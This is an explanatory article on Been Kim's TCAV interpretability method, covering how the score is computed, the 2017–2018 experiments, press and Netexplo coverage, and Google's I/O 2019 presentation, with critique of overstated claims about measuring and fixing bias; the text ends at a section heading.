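# TCAV in public: Been Kim's interpretability method at Google I/O 2019 and the Netexplo award

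## What does TCAV measure, and what had it shown by 2019?

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) is a method for checking whether a trained neural network's predictions are sensitive to a concept that a person has chosen, such as "striped" or "male". Been Kim, a computer scientist with a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it with colleagues at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. TCAV is part of interpretability research, which aims to make the workings or decisions of AI models understandable to people. It received attention outside the technical literature, which is rare for such methods. Kim lists on her website a UNESCO Netexplo award and an appearance at Google's 2019 developer conference, Google I/O.

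An image classifier takes in the colour values of a picture's pixels and outputs a score for each of its classes, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". Between the input and the output are many layers of simple units, each of which computes a number, called its activation, from the numbers in the layer below. TCAV addresses the difficulty that these activations aren't labelled with the concepts people use to explain a picture, such as a zebra's stripes.

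A popular tool for explaining a model's prediction was the saliency map, a picture showing how strongly each pixel affected that prediction. Kim, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) objected in *TCAV*, the first version of their paper, that users cannot choose what such a map highlights and that its brightness has no clear unit. If a cat's ears are brighter in one map than in another, nobody can tell what follows. Kim's slides for *Interpretability beyond feature attribution* use a photograph that a network labels "cash machine" and that also has a person in it. A saliency map cannot settle whether the person mattered to the label, whether the person's glasses did, or whether the answer would hold for other pictures of cash machines.

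One option is to build a different model that is simple enough for people to read directly. Kim and colleagues called this the gold standard for anyone able to adopt it, but such models can be less accurate, and an organisation with a working network may not want to replace it. TCAV therefore gives a "post-training" explanation, which leaves the trained model unchanged. The explanation is also "global", meaning that it covers a whole class of images, whereas a saliency map covers only one.

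### The method, step by step

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" output. She collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The striped pictures are TCAV's only definition of the concept. In the 2017 experiments, Kim and colleagues used between 30 and 500 pictures per concept. "Striped" doesn't need to have been a label in the network's training data.

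She runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer. If the layer has *m* units, each picture becomes a list of *m* numbers, or a point in a space of *m* dimensions. She then trains a linear classifier, a simple model that separates two groups of points with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector at right angles to that boundary, pointing to the side of the striped pictures. Moving a picture's activations along it makes them more like the activations that striped pictures produce at that layer.

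So far the zebra output has played no part. Take one zebra photograph *x*. Write *f<sub>l</sub>(x)* for its activations at layer *l*, *v* for the CAV of concept *C* at that layer, and *h<sub>l,k</sub>* for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the score for class *k*, here "zebra". The analyst computes how fast the zebra score changes when the activations move a tiny distance ε along the CAV. This rate is a directional derivative:

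$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \varepsilon v) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\varepsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

The gradient, ∇*h*, is the list of rates at which the class score changes with each activation. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If *S* is positive, a small step toward "striped" raises the zebra score for this photograph.

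Finally she does the same for every photograph in the set *X<sub>k</sub>* of zebra pictures and counts the positive results:

$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which a small step in the concept's direction raises the model's output for that class. In *α-TCAV* (2026), Schnoor, Said and colleagues interpret values near 1 as a mostly positive influence, values near 0 as mostly negative, and values near 0.5 as neutral.

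Kim's group originally used a different procedure. In 2017 they added the whole CAV to the activations and counted the photographs whose class probability rose. They called this "a bit ad-hoc", because the vector's length may depend on how the classifier's training went. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues switched to the derivative in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the version of the paper rewritten for the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning. This solved the problem, because the vector's length doesn't affect whether the derivative is positive.

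A high TCAV score can still occur by chance. In 2017 Kim and colleagues found that even a CAV trained to separate one set of random pictures from another often came out as relevant to zebras, as did a CAV for a "lace-like" texture. This happens because the network represents zebra photographs similarly, so a random direction that happens to point toward them can produce a positive derivative for most of them.

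As a safeguard, Kim and colleagues train the classifier many times in the 2018 version, typically 500, each time against a different set of random pictures. Each run produces a CAV and a score. Random directions should lean toward the class about as often as away from it, so their scores should average about 0.5. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average of the concept's scores differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. If the test cannot rule out 0.5, the analyst drops the concept.

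Skipping this step is risky. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, point out that an analyst may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next from the same network and concept, only because the random pictures differ. Averaging helps because the variance of the average falls in proportion to the number of runs. But the sample command in Kim and colleagues' published code uses only two random runs, far too few for a t-test to have much power. The test also guards only against chance, so it cannot confirm that a CAV stands for the intended concept and nothing else, a weakness that Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) later examined in *Explaining Explainability*.

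### An invented example: the doctor classifier

The numbers in this example are invented. A network has a class "doctor", and an analyst has 200 photographs of doctors. She trains a CAV for "male" and computes the derivative for each photograph. The derivative is positive for 170 photographs and negative for 30, so the TCAV score is 170/200 = 0.85.

The 85% means that a small step toward "male" would raise the network's doctor score for 170 of the 200 photographs. A photograph of a woman can be among the 170, so the figure is not the percentage of doctors in the photographs who are men. It also doesn't measure how much being male contributes to the label, because TCAV counts the photographs whose doctor score would rise and ignores the size of each rise.

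Suppose the analyst also tests "eyeglasses", with a CAV of the same length. The derivatives are positive in 170 photographs for both concepts, but the positive ones are around 2 for "male" and around 0.002 for "eyeglasses". A small step toward "male" therefore changes the doctor score about a thousand times as much as the same step toward "eyeglasses", yet both concepts have a TCAV score of 0.85. The TCAV score can also be high when the average derivative is negative. If the 170 positive derivatives are 0.01 each and the 30 negative ones are −5 each, the average is about −0.74, and the TCAV score is still 0.85.

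Kim and colleagues noted in 2018 that the score depends only on the sign of the derivative and that a different measure could account for its size. Schnoor and colleagues build such a measure, in which a photograph with a derivative close to zero counts as roughly half a vote. But descriptions of the method were less precise than the formula from the start. In her slides, Kim describes the goal as a quantitative explanation of "how much" a concept such as gender or race mattered to a prediction, whereas the formula measures how often the derivative is positive.

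### The experiments

In 2017 Kim and colleagues first checked whether CAVs capture their concepts. They tested the linear classifiers on pictures held back from training. The classifiers separated colours easily at every layer of the network, and their accuracy on objects improved in the higher layers, which fits earlier findings about where networks represent simple and complex things. The team also sorted photographs by how closely their activations lined up with a CAV. The corgi pictures nearest to "striped" contained a striped tube or vertical blinds.

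The main tests used two image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. As expected, "striped" mattered to "zebra" and "red" to "fire engine". Less comfortably, Kim and colleagues (2018) also found "female" relevant to the class "apron" and race relevant to "ping-pong ball", although neither network's training data had labels for gender or race. The ping-pong result quantified a pattern that Stock and Cisse had already described qualitatively. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a University of Tübingen textbook, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) read the ping-pong chart as showing that the East Asian and African concepts were the important ones.

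The 2017 version has more cases of this sort. "Baby" mattered to "school bus", probably because some of the pictures showed young children riding in the bus or standing in front of it. "Red" mattered to "cucumber", probably because tomatoes and carrots appeared in the same pictures. These are spurious correlations, patterns in the training data that a model uses although they are irrelevant to the task. "Arms" mattered to "dumbbell", and Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures of arms to find this.

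Findings like these are persuasive partly because they are plausible, but nobody knew independently what GoogLeNet used to recognise a zebra. Mucsányi and colleagues warn against judging an explanation by whether it matches what a person would expect, a mistake they call confirmation bias, because the network may have relied on something else entirely.

Kim's group therefore built a test in which they could know what a network was using. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each picture. Then they trained several networks, varying how often the captions were wrong. A network could learn the classes from the image, the caption, or both, so the group tested each one on photographs without captions. Accuracy would hold up if the network had been using the image and fall if it had relied on the caption. The TCAV scores for the two concepts closely followed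 this ground truth. This is the paper's best evidence that the score tracks what a network uses, but the test was small and run under favorable conditions, with three classes and two candidate concepts that the experimenters had planted.

Kim and her colleagues next tried saliency maps on the same problem. Fifty workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw two kinds of map for each of the three classes, all from one network, and judged how important the image and the caption had been. According to Kim's slides, the maps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In more than half of the cases the workers reached no significant consensus, and they were very confident even when they were wrong. This is a dismal result for saliency maps, at least on this question. The workers judged only maps, so the experiment does not show that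 people understand TCAV scores any better.

In the last experiment, Kim's group used a network that predicted diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that threatens sight, with about 85% accuracy. Doctors grade the disease from 0 to 4 by signs visible in the retina, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels or scars from earlier laser treatment. The group trained CAVs for these signs and compared the scores with an expert's view of which signs belong to which grade. At grade 4, where the network was accurate, the scores matched the expert's view. At grade 1, where it was less accurate, a sign that doctors associate with a more severe grade also scored high. Kim notes in her slides that the network often confused grade 1 with grade 2. The scores therefore differed from doctors' views where the network was making mistakes, and in the direction of those mistakes. Scores that only reflected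 textbook knowledge would not have shown this pattern, but two grades from one network are weak evidence for a general claim.

In 2018 Kim and colleagues drew a modest conclusion from all this: TCAV could be a useful technique "in an analyst's toolbox".

Google used a doctor classifier, alongside the zebra, to present TCAV in its 2019 keynote, but neither the 2018 paper nor Kim's slides report a TCAV score for a doctor classifier. In the introduction to the 2017 version, Kim and colleagues proposed testing whether gender mattered more than "wearing scrubs" when a network recognises a doctor, but they reported no such test. The text of the 2018 paper mentions doctors only in an appendix, among photographs that the researchers sorted by their similarity to a concept such as "lab coat". This sorting does not use the network's output for any class, so it does not produce a TCAV score. In her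 slides, Kim sketches a score for "doctor", with the labels "women" and "not women", under the title "Goal of TCAV". The sketch comes before any results and gives no number. Mucsányi and colleagues reproduce it as an intuitive example of how the method works.

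## How did TCAV reach the press, and what did the Netexplo award recognise?

TCAV reached general readers through *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*, an interview with Kim by the journalist John Pavlus, which the online science magazine Quanta published on 10 January 2019. Kim recommends it on her website as "a great description of what I do and why", so it is a good guide to how she wanted outsiders to understand her work, although the magazine edited and condensed her answers.

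### Kim's explanation for lay readers

Pavlus introduced TCAV as a response to the "black box" problem, in which a neural network can give good answers but nobody can tell how it reached them. His example was Deep Patient, a system at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York that identified patients at risk of conditions such as liver cancer, though nobody could tell exactly which features of the data it relied on. Kim thought people might abandon AI over this problem. She argued that they had already abandoned the expert systems of the 1980s, even though those programs did certain tasks more cheaply than human operators. She admitted that a repeat looked unlikely for now because of the hype and money around AI.

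Some researchers study a network as a scientific object and want to know all its "gory details". Kim mostly worked on what she called interpretability for responsible AI, which aims to understand a model just well enough to use it safely. She compared this to cutting down a tree in her backyard. She doesn't fully understand how a chainsaw works, but she can learn from the manual how not to cut her finger, so she would rather use it than spend five hours with a handsaw, which is easier to understand. The analogy explains the goal well, but it makes the research sound more advanced than it was, because the people who write a chainsaw's manual know how the saw works, and nobody understood a large neural network that well.

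Instead of a manual, Kim proposed checking whether a model reflects what experts already know. Doctors who examine a cell specimen for cancer may look for "fused glands" and consider the patient's age and any past chemotherapy. If a model uses the same factors, Kim argued, doctors can understand it better. They can also test for factors that ought to be irrelevant. For example, if they notice that the model finds cancer in many images with a bluish tint, a high TCAV score for "blue" would indicate a problem with the model.

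Only one of the three medical factors, fused glands, clearly suits TCAV. Kim told Pavlus that a concept for an image model has to be something pictures can show, and that "love", for instance, would be really hard. A patient's age or past chemotherapy is hard for the same reason, unless it leaves visible traces in the specimen.

Kim used the phrase "translator for humans" to describe the step from pixels to concepts. She pointed out that people describe a photograph by mentioning a dog with puffy hair, not by reciting the colour values of pixels 100 to 200. The phrase is a little misleading, because TCAV tests only the concepts that a user proposes, while a translator passes on whatever the speaker says. Pavlus asked what happens if people don't know what to ask. Kim's group was writing up a version that would discover concepts automatically, but she considered human involvement "the crux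 of interpretability". Medical experts usually had their own list of concepts. One doctor who treated diabetic retinopathy was excited about TCAV because it let her test her many hypotheses about what the model was doing.

Pavlus also asked whether TCAV was essentially about creating trust in AI, and Kim said it was not. She said psychology studies had repeatedly shown that people are gullible, so it is fairly easy to fool someone into trusting a system. She described the goal of interpretability as the opposite, "to tell you if a system is not safe to use". By that standard, an explanation fails if it reassures people about a flawed model.

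Other outlets soon condensed the interview. Robitzki's *Google Brain Built a Translator so AI Can Explain Itself*, on the technology news site Futurism, kept Kim's chainsaw analogy and her point that a tool can be useful even if it only flags potential problems. In his headline the AI explains itself, whereas Kim wanted people to ask the questions. Pavlus had encouraged this reading by writing in his introduction that Kim wanted to build AI software "that can explain itself to anyone".

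Robitzki also added an example that isn't in the interview. He wrote that people using a facial recognition algorithm could use TCAV to determine how much race counted when the algorithm compared faces with a database of known criminals or evaluated job applications. The idea had some basis, since Kim and colleagues had found race relevant to the class "ping-pong ball". But their 2018 paper doesn't test TCAV on facial recognition. A TCAV score also requires a class, such as "zebra", whose output can rise or fall, and a system that decides whether two photographs show the same person doesn't obviously have one.

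The trade press was more restrained. Biometric Update's *Google Brain researcher discusses AI translator project* described TCAV, Google's What-If Tool and a Microsoft project for detecting bias as tools that can warn of problems in an algorithm. It also included Kim's caveat that her approach can help make AI safe enough to use but does not provide a deep understanding of it. Both retellings relied on Quanta for Kim's account of TCAV, and neither quoted another researcher.

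### The Netexplo award

Three months after the interview, TCAV received a Netexplo award. Netexplo was an observatory that looked for digital innovations around the world and helped companies learn from them. According to the startup directory Motherbase, it dates from 2007 and has been called 2050Now La Maison since 2024. The French senator Catherine Morin-Desailly addressed Thierry Happe and Martine Bidegain as Netexplo's cofounders in her speech to its 2013 forum (*Introduction de Mme Catherine Morin-Desailly*, 2013).

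UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, was the forum's patron and provided the venue, its Paris headquarters. In a letter to partner organisations, UNESCO (2017) described that year's forum as "organized with UNESCO's support". Furhat Robotics (2019), a maker of social robots that won an award alongside TCAV, went further and said UNESCO had co-hosted the forum since 2011.

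Accounts differ on whether UNESCO also chose the winners. Furhat Robotics announced that UNESCO and Netexplo had selected it. The fashion company CuteCircuit named UNESCO in the title of its *UNESCO Netexplo Innovation Award 2019* (2019) but credited the Netexplo observatory with the selection. Kim also calls hers a UNESCO Netexplo award. D-ID (2019), an Israeli company that protects photographs of faces from recognition software, called its prize just a "Netexplo Award". In its draft programme for an earlier forum, Netexplo (2017) said that an international network spotted 2,000 innovations and that Netexplo then analysed them to choose the ten most outstanding.

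The fullest account of the 2019 selection is *Discovering emerging digital innovation* (2019), an article in the Kenyan newspaper Nation by Bitange Ndemo, then an associate professor at the University of Nairobi's School of Business. Ndemo was not an independent observer, because he sat on the advisory board of academics that, by his account, UNESCO and Netexplo had created to find and recommend innovations. The board therefore gave UNESCO at least a formal connection to the selection, though Ndemo does not describe UNESCO's own staff examining the candidates.

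According to Ndemo, the forum attracted 2,500 entries, which several rounds of evaluation reduced to 100 with high potential and then to the ten with the greatest impact. Ndemo also wrote that the board's network searches for innovations and recommends them, so a project could apparently be entered without applying. TCAV was one of the ten winners announced on 17 April 2019.

The audience then voted to give one of the ten a top prize. The 2017 Netexplo programme gives an idea of the format. Winners had 35-minute slots spread over two days, and the vote ended with a two-minute countdown. In 2019 CuteCircuit gave a live demonstration of its SoundShirt, which turns an orchestra's music into vibrations so that deaf people can feel it, and won a golden robot. According to Ndemo, 1,500 delegates voted.

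They chose I-Cut, a Kenyan app against female genital mutilation. It connects girls at risk with rescue centres, lets users call the police for someone else, and offers medical and legal help to those who have already suffered mutilation. The World Economic Forum (2017) had already carried a report on its makers, five schoolgirls aged 15 to 17 from the city of Kisumu, as they prepared to compete for $15,000 in California at Technovation, an international contest for girls who develop apps.

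Neither Ndemo nor Kim's website names the person who accepted TCAV's award. Ndemo mentions a forum talk on farming and healthcare by Cisse, a researcher from Google's AI lab in Africa, but doesn't connect it with TCAV.

In Furhat Robotics' announcement, Marcus Goddard, Netexplo's vice-president for intelligence, gave the general criteria as "innovative use of technology and potential social impact". TCAV was a reasonable choice by both criteria. It gave people a new way to examine networks that were already in use, and they could use it to ask about race, gender or a medical diagnosis. But a judge could find TCAV promising without running it on a network, and Ndemo, Furhat Robotics, D-ID and CuteCircuit mention no technical test of any candidate in their descriptions of the selection.

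The winners were also probably too different to judge by a single technical standard. The delegates had to compare a statistical test for neural networks with a social robot, a vibrating shirt and an app meant to rescue girls from mutilation. The award, which Google later cited in a progress report, is evidence that people who followed digital innovation thought TCAV could matter to society. The evidence that TCAV scores are accurate came from the research, mainly from the small experiment with captions.

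### How a count became a "weight"

Ndemo gave TCAV a few sentences in his article, repeating the phrase "translator for humans" and describing the method as revealing "the weight given to each concept" in an AI's decision. He appears to attribute these words to Kim, but the quoted passage calls TCAV "her solution", so someone else probably wrote it. He also quotes descriptions of I-Cut, the SoundShirt and a South African chatbot without naming a source. All four descriptions may come from the forum's material on the finalists.

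Journalists had been using the word "weight" to explain TCAV since January. Pavlus wrote in Quanta Magazine that a person could use TCAV to determine "how much weight" a system gives to stripes when it identifies zebras. Robitzki wrote of how much algorithms "weighted" different factors, and the news digest OODA Loop of how heavily an AI weighted "stripes". Biometric Update referred instead to "the extent of the role" of a concept. Kim had offered this reading before the journalists did, promising in her slides to show "how much" a concept mattered.

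The TCAV score counts images, so unlike a weight, it doesn't measure the size of a concept's effect. The version in Ndemo's article is also wrong because "the weight given to each concept" suggests a complete list of what went into a decision, with weights that add up to the whole. TCAV gives a separate score for each concept a user thinks to test, and these scores don't add up to a total.

Kim's explanation of the score in Quanta Magazine was also inaccurate. She told Pavlus that a doctor collects perhaps 20 images of fused glands and puts them into the model. In her account, TCAV then measures how much the probability of a cancer prediction increases "when we add in these labeled pictures" and gives a number between zero and one. In fact, the pictures of fused glands only define the concept, and the score is a count over a different set of images, those in the class "cancer". Even the 2017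 procedure, which used probabilities, only counted images.

She had been more exact with a technical audience. *Model interpretability with TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors)*, a blog post from the software company Domino, quotes a talk she gave at MLconf, a machine learning conference. She asked her listeners to imagine 100 pictures of zebras and defined the score by "how many of them returned positive directional derivative". This definition is correct and hardly longer than the one in Quanta. A lay version could have been "how many of the zebra pictures the model would rate as more zebra-like if they had a little more stripe".

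Kim also told Pavlus that a concept is unimportant if the probability doesn't increase. But a score near zero points to a negative influence, and a concept that consistently counts against a cancer diagnosis may matter a lot to a doctor. She mentioned the statistical test against random vectors, but described a failed test as meaning both "I don't know" and that the concept doesn't look important. Only "I don't know" is a safe conclusion, because a test with too few runs can miss a real effect.

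These differences matter when TCAV is used to find flaws, as Kim recommended. Suppose a hypothetical cancer model has two flaws. A step toward "blue" raises the cancer output in 95 of 100 cancer images, but by so little that it would rarely change a diagnosis. A step toward "scratched slide" raises it in only 60, but by much more. The TCAV scores are 0.95 and 0.60. A doctor who mistook these scores for weights would worry about the blue tint first, although the scratches are more likely to cause a wrong diagnosis.

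## What did Google say about TCAV at I/O 2019, and how was it reported?

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, presented TCAV in the opening keynote of Google I/O on 7 May 2019, three weeks after the Netexplo award. He spoke to thousands of developers at the Shoreline Amphitheatre in Mountain View, California, and a much larger audience online. His theme was building "a more helpful Google for everyone". The technology analyst Levent-Levi (2019), in *Google I/O 2019 was all about AI, Privacy and Accessibility*, timed the part explaining "for everyone" at 19 of roughly 100 minutes. That part covered bias in AI, privacy and security, and accessibility for people with disabilities. The remarks on bias, including TCAV, come to about 360 words.

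### The keynote passage

Pichai turned to "building AI for everyone" first. According to the transcript on The Singju Post, he said that bias had been a concern in science long before machine learning, but that AI raised the stakes. He argued that knowing whether a model works wasn't enough and that "we need to know how it works". He said Google didn't want its models to reinforce bias from the real world, so it was doing basic research to "improve the transparency of machine learning models and reduce bias". His example was TCAV. He therefore linked the method to both transparency and bias reduction, although the experiments that Kim's group had published concerned only transparency.

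He then contrasted the low-level features that most models seem to use, such as edges or the colour of a single pixel, with concepts familiar to people, such as a zebra's stripes. Kim and her colleagues make the same contrast near the start of their 2018 abstract.

Pichai credited TCAV to "Google AI researchers" and named neither Kim nor any of her six co-authors. A few minutes later he did name two other researchers, Dimitri and Chet, when he described how they came to develop Live Transcribe, an app that captions conversations for people who are deaf or hard of hearing. He also called TCAV a "new methodology", though the first version of the paper dated from 2017.

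Pichai's next example was a model that detects zebras. He said that anyone with such a model would want to know which variables it uses, and that TCAV "can help you understand if the concept of stripes was important". In this case stripes were an important predictor, which made sense. This is the only TCAV result in the speech, and it matches the published experiments.

Pichai presented the doctor classifier as a hypothetical, introducing it with the word "suppose". If most of the training pictures showed men with coats and stethoscopes, he said, the model could wrongly treat being male as important to the prediction. He didn't say that anyone had trained such a model or run TCAV on it. He also didn't say that TCAV would catch the problem, although most listeners would have inferred this from the zebra example just before.

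His last example was an imagined AI system that helps to detect skin cancer. He said it would have to recognise a wide variety of skin tones, representative of the whole population, to be effective. This is a point about training data. A developer would normally check for the problem by comparing the system's error rates on lighter and darker skin, without using TCAV. Google later faced this difficulty with a real product, DermAssist, which helps people understand skin conditions. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) reported good early results across self-reported ethnicities but said the company needed to do more work on the darkest and lightest skin tones.

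Pichai finished by promising that Google would identify and address bias in its own models and share "tools and open data sets" with developers. He didn't say that TCAV was one of those tools or that its code was available. No one mentioned TCAV again in the keynote, which Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, closed with 16 minutes on research that included language models, lung cancer screening and flood forecasts.

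### How Google's other texts described TCAV

Pichai went further in his blog post from the same day, *At I/O '19* (2019), where he wrote that Google was using TCAV to "address bias in machine learning" and make models more interpretable. He also explicitly connected the doctor example to TCAV, writing that the method "could reveal" whether a model had mistakenly treated being male as important because the training data contained more pictures of male doctors. He added that Google had open-sourced TCAV "so everyone can make their AI systems fairer and more interpretable". Google (2019) also published the post in Spanish for Latin America, and the Chinese version from Google (2019) repeats the promise of fairer systems.

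The strongest wording about TCAV is on Accelerate with Google, a company site about inclusive product design. In *Inclusive Design showcased on opening day of Google I/O 2019*, Upadhyaya (2019) wrote that researchers were working on TCAV to prevent models from making assumptions that can reinforce biases. Upadhyaya added that, with the code available, everyone could "detect and prevent biases in their AI systems".

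The software's developers were more careful in the description that Google attached to its TCAV package in June 2019. They called TCAV a method "to understand what signals your neural networks models uses for prediction". They also wrote that people who know little about machine learning can understand the explanations if they understand the concept. They mentioned race and gender as concepts that users could test, but the description doesn't contain the words "bias" or "fair".

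| Text | What TCAV offers |
|---|---|
| Keynote (The Singju Post) | Helps people "understand" whether a concept was important |
| Blog post (Pichai) | Lets everyone make AI systems "fairer and more interpretable" |
| Accelerate with Google (Upadhyaya) | Lets everyone "detect and prevent biases" |
| Software description (Google) | Shows what signals a network uses for its predictions |

These descriptions imply different benefits. Learning that a model relies on gender does not make it fairer. Somebody still has to change the model, its training data or the way people use it, and neither Pichai nor Upadhyaya mentioned this step.

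At I/O 2019, Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Google's fairness team, described a Google model that rated how likely readers were to find a comment toxic (a transcript of the session is on the language-learning site VoiceTube). The model gave "I am straight" a score of 0.04 and "I am gay" a score of 0.86. The team compared sentences that differed only in the identity they mentioned, and measured how often the model made mistakes about each group. They then added training examples, including short artificial sentences about identity. By the model's sixth version, the gaps between groups had shrunk. Doshi warned, though, that these results came from artificial sentences and that real comments were harder.

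Doshi's team found this bias in the model's outputs and reduced it by changing the training. She didn't mention TCAV as part of that work. She referred only once to new methods that the audience had "heard in the keynote on Tuesday". The transcriber couldn't make out the name she gave, but it was almost certainly TCAV. For practical use she recommended other tools. The What-If Tool let developers change one feature of an example, such as a person's age, and see whether the prediction changed. Fairness Indicators, due later that year, would compare error rates between groups, and Model Cards would document a model's intended uses and limits.

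### When Google released the code

Upadhyaya also wrote that Google had announced in the keynote that TCAV "is now available as open source". Pichai made no such announcement when he presented the method. The TCAV repository on the code-sharing site GitHub dates from 3 July 2018, ten months before the keynote, according to the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms.

A repository can start out private, so this date alone doesn't prove that the code was public then. But Silverton Consulting's blog post *Decoding deep learning* (28 January 2019) directed readers to the GitHub page and its step-by-step notebook. The blogger had learned of TCAV from Quanta and wanted to try it on a model that predicted how popular his posts would be. TCAV was therefore open source more than three months before Pichai's speech, and probably from July 2018.

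Upadhyaya's mistake probably came from Pichai's blog post. The post's statement "We've open-sourced TCAV" is true, but it sounds new because it appears in a list of the day's announcements.

Google made the code easier to use around this time. On 5 June 2019, four weeks after the keynote, it released the first installable package, so users no longer had to copy the code by hand. Two updates followed on 10 June. TensorFlow's *Releases*, the version history on GitHub, also lists a redesign that made TCAV easier to use with different types of models and data.

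### TCAV and Google's AI Principles

By the time of the keynote, Google had spent almost a year trying to show that it developed AI responsibly. In June 2018 it had published its AI Principles, a charter for developing and using AI. Axios' *New tools are making artificial intelligence more fair* (2018) noted that this followed an outcry over the company's work with governments. The charter lists seven objectives and four kinds of application that Google said it would not pursue, such as weapons. The second objective is to "avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias", which Pichai echoed on stage. The fourth calls for AI that is accountable to people and provides "relevant explanations". TCAV fits the fourth objective more directly, but Pichai presented it mainly under the second.

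Google had just tried and failed to bring in outside advice. On 26 March 2019 it introduced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. The company said in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) that the council's eight members would meet four times that year to consider difficult questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

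The council lasted little more than a week. According to Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*, one person declined the invitation, and Google staff petitioned against another. On 4 April Google told the news site Vox that it was ending the council (Piper, 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*). Reuters' *Google to pull plug on AI ethics council* (2019) reported this the next day. Google explained that the council couldn't function as intended "in the current environment".

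Pichai didn't mention the council when he discussed bias at I/O a month later, and there is no evidence that Google included TCAV because the council had failed. Both were answers to public concern, but the council would have given outsiders at least an advisory role in how Google handled fairness. Google could present TCAV, a research method, without giving outsiders any role in its decisions.

Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* covers both the council and TCAV. Google took more of the blame for the council in this report, admitting that it had not consulted enough about the members' expertise, the council's role or how it would use their advice. Under technical progress, it reported "continued progress in quantifying the importance of a user-chosen high-level concept", with gender as the example, and mentioned a tool based on TCAV that helps doctors navigate medical images.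 It then cited the Netexplo award. As "user-chosen" indicates, TCAV tests only the concepts people propose, which Pichai had left out of his speech.

Google listed TCAV in the report under "Interpretability tools and research", not under "Fairness tools and research", which includes the What-If Tool and Model Cards. This classification is better than the one in the keynote. TCAV is missing from the appendix's list of 12 new tools. The appendix does include a paper, then awaiting publication, on the causal effect of concepts, which Kim sums up on her website as "Make TCAV causal".

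Google did not make TCAV central to its messaging on responsible AI. *Responsible AI*, the Google blog post that introduced the one-year report, did not include TCAV among its four examples of the company's tools and research. That November, Google Cloud launched a commercial product for explaining predictions. The Register's *Explain yourself, mister* (2019) reported that the product gave customers more information about the features behind a prediction, which is the kind of explanation Kim's group had wanted to move beyond. Google suggested pairing it with the What-If Tool. Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) also left TCAV out of the four tools it highlighted, which included Fairness Indicators, by then part of two dozen of the company's internal product pipelines.

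Lewis Åkerman (2020), in *Ask a Techspert*, later interviewed Kim for a Google series that explains technology to beginners. She explained the idea behind TCAV without naming the method, again contrasting pixels with concepts but this time using a cat's whiskers as her example.

Kim was also more cautious in this interview than Google had been in 2019. She warned that people "read what they want to read" into an explanation, so a model's results should be presented as a clear, quantitative statement that leaves little room for interpretation. She thought questions such as what defines fairness were even harder and required people from several disciplines. She said interpretability could help people use machine learning fairly and safely, but didn't claim that an explanation makes a model fair.

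### The press coverage

TCAV was a minor story at I/O. VentureBeat (2019) treated privacy as the main theme of Google's AI news and focused on federated learning, a way of training models without collecting people's raw data. Levent-Levi discussed federated learning and speech recognition from the "for everyone" part, but not TCAV.

Sawant (2019) was one of the reporters who covered TCAV, in *Google I/O 2019* for the Indian news site Firstpost. Sawant correctly described TCAV as showing the qualities a network may use for its predictions, but also wrote that its "main aim is to reduce the biases that exist in the real world". Pichai had said only that Google didn't want its models to reinforce such biases. Sawant also went beyond the speech in the doctor example, writing that the model's factors "would show up" and that "male" would immediately raise a flag as gender bias. In fact, a person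 has to think of testing "male" and then decide whether the result is a problem.

Sawant added that there was no clear timeline for using TCAV on a mass scale, but did not mention that developers could already download it. Google India paid for the site's travel and accommodation, according to a disclosure at the end of the article.

The trade site Analytics Insight ran an article headlined *AI/ML Model Bias to be Addressed with TCAV Technology, says Google CEO*. The body is more careful, describing TCAV as a method for understanding what signals a model uses and saying that it could "theoretically" pick up signals that might lead to bias. But the article also quotes Pichai as saying that a more helpful Google "means addressing bias". That sentence isn't in the transcript of his remarks on bias. It looks like a summary of the speech that ended up inside quotation marks, and it makes the headline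 seem closer to his words than it was.

Some later descriptions were more modest. In July, Champayne (2019) wrote in *Okay Google* that TCAV dissects models "to try and understand why they make certain decisions" and that relying on technology alone is not enough. An undated article in Analytics India Magazine called TCAV Google's novel approach "to tackle bias", but it did describe a published result, the link between "female" and "apron".

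Business Insider (2019) left out TCAV. Its reporter kept the doctor and skin cancer examples, mentioned Google's promise to work on bias, and praised Pichai for explaining how easily well-meaning computer scientists can build a biased model. One advantage of leaving out TCAV was that the article couldn't suggest Google already had a technical solution.

The reporter was more interested in regulation, a word Pichai hadn't used. Microsoft had been calling for rules on AI, and in February Amazon joined it. Google had also supported regulation that month, but in a paper arguing that regulators should mostly hold back. Business Insider considered Pichai's commitment to fair AI the least a company could offer, and asked of the big AI developers, "Should we simply trust them?" TCAV could not have settled this question, since Google had no obligation to run it on its own products or publish the scores.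 When Google introduced its one-year report, it said it supported "smart regulation tailored to specific sectors and use cases".

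## Can TCAV do what the public was told?

By mid-2019, the public had heard that TCAV could show whether a model relied on a concept such as "male", find hidden bias and make AI fairer, and that everyone could use it. Most of the research testing these claims since then has concerned the first one, and Kim co-wrote two of the papers most critical of the method.

### Does a high score mean that the model relies on the concept?

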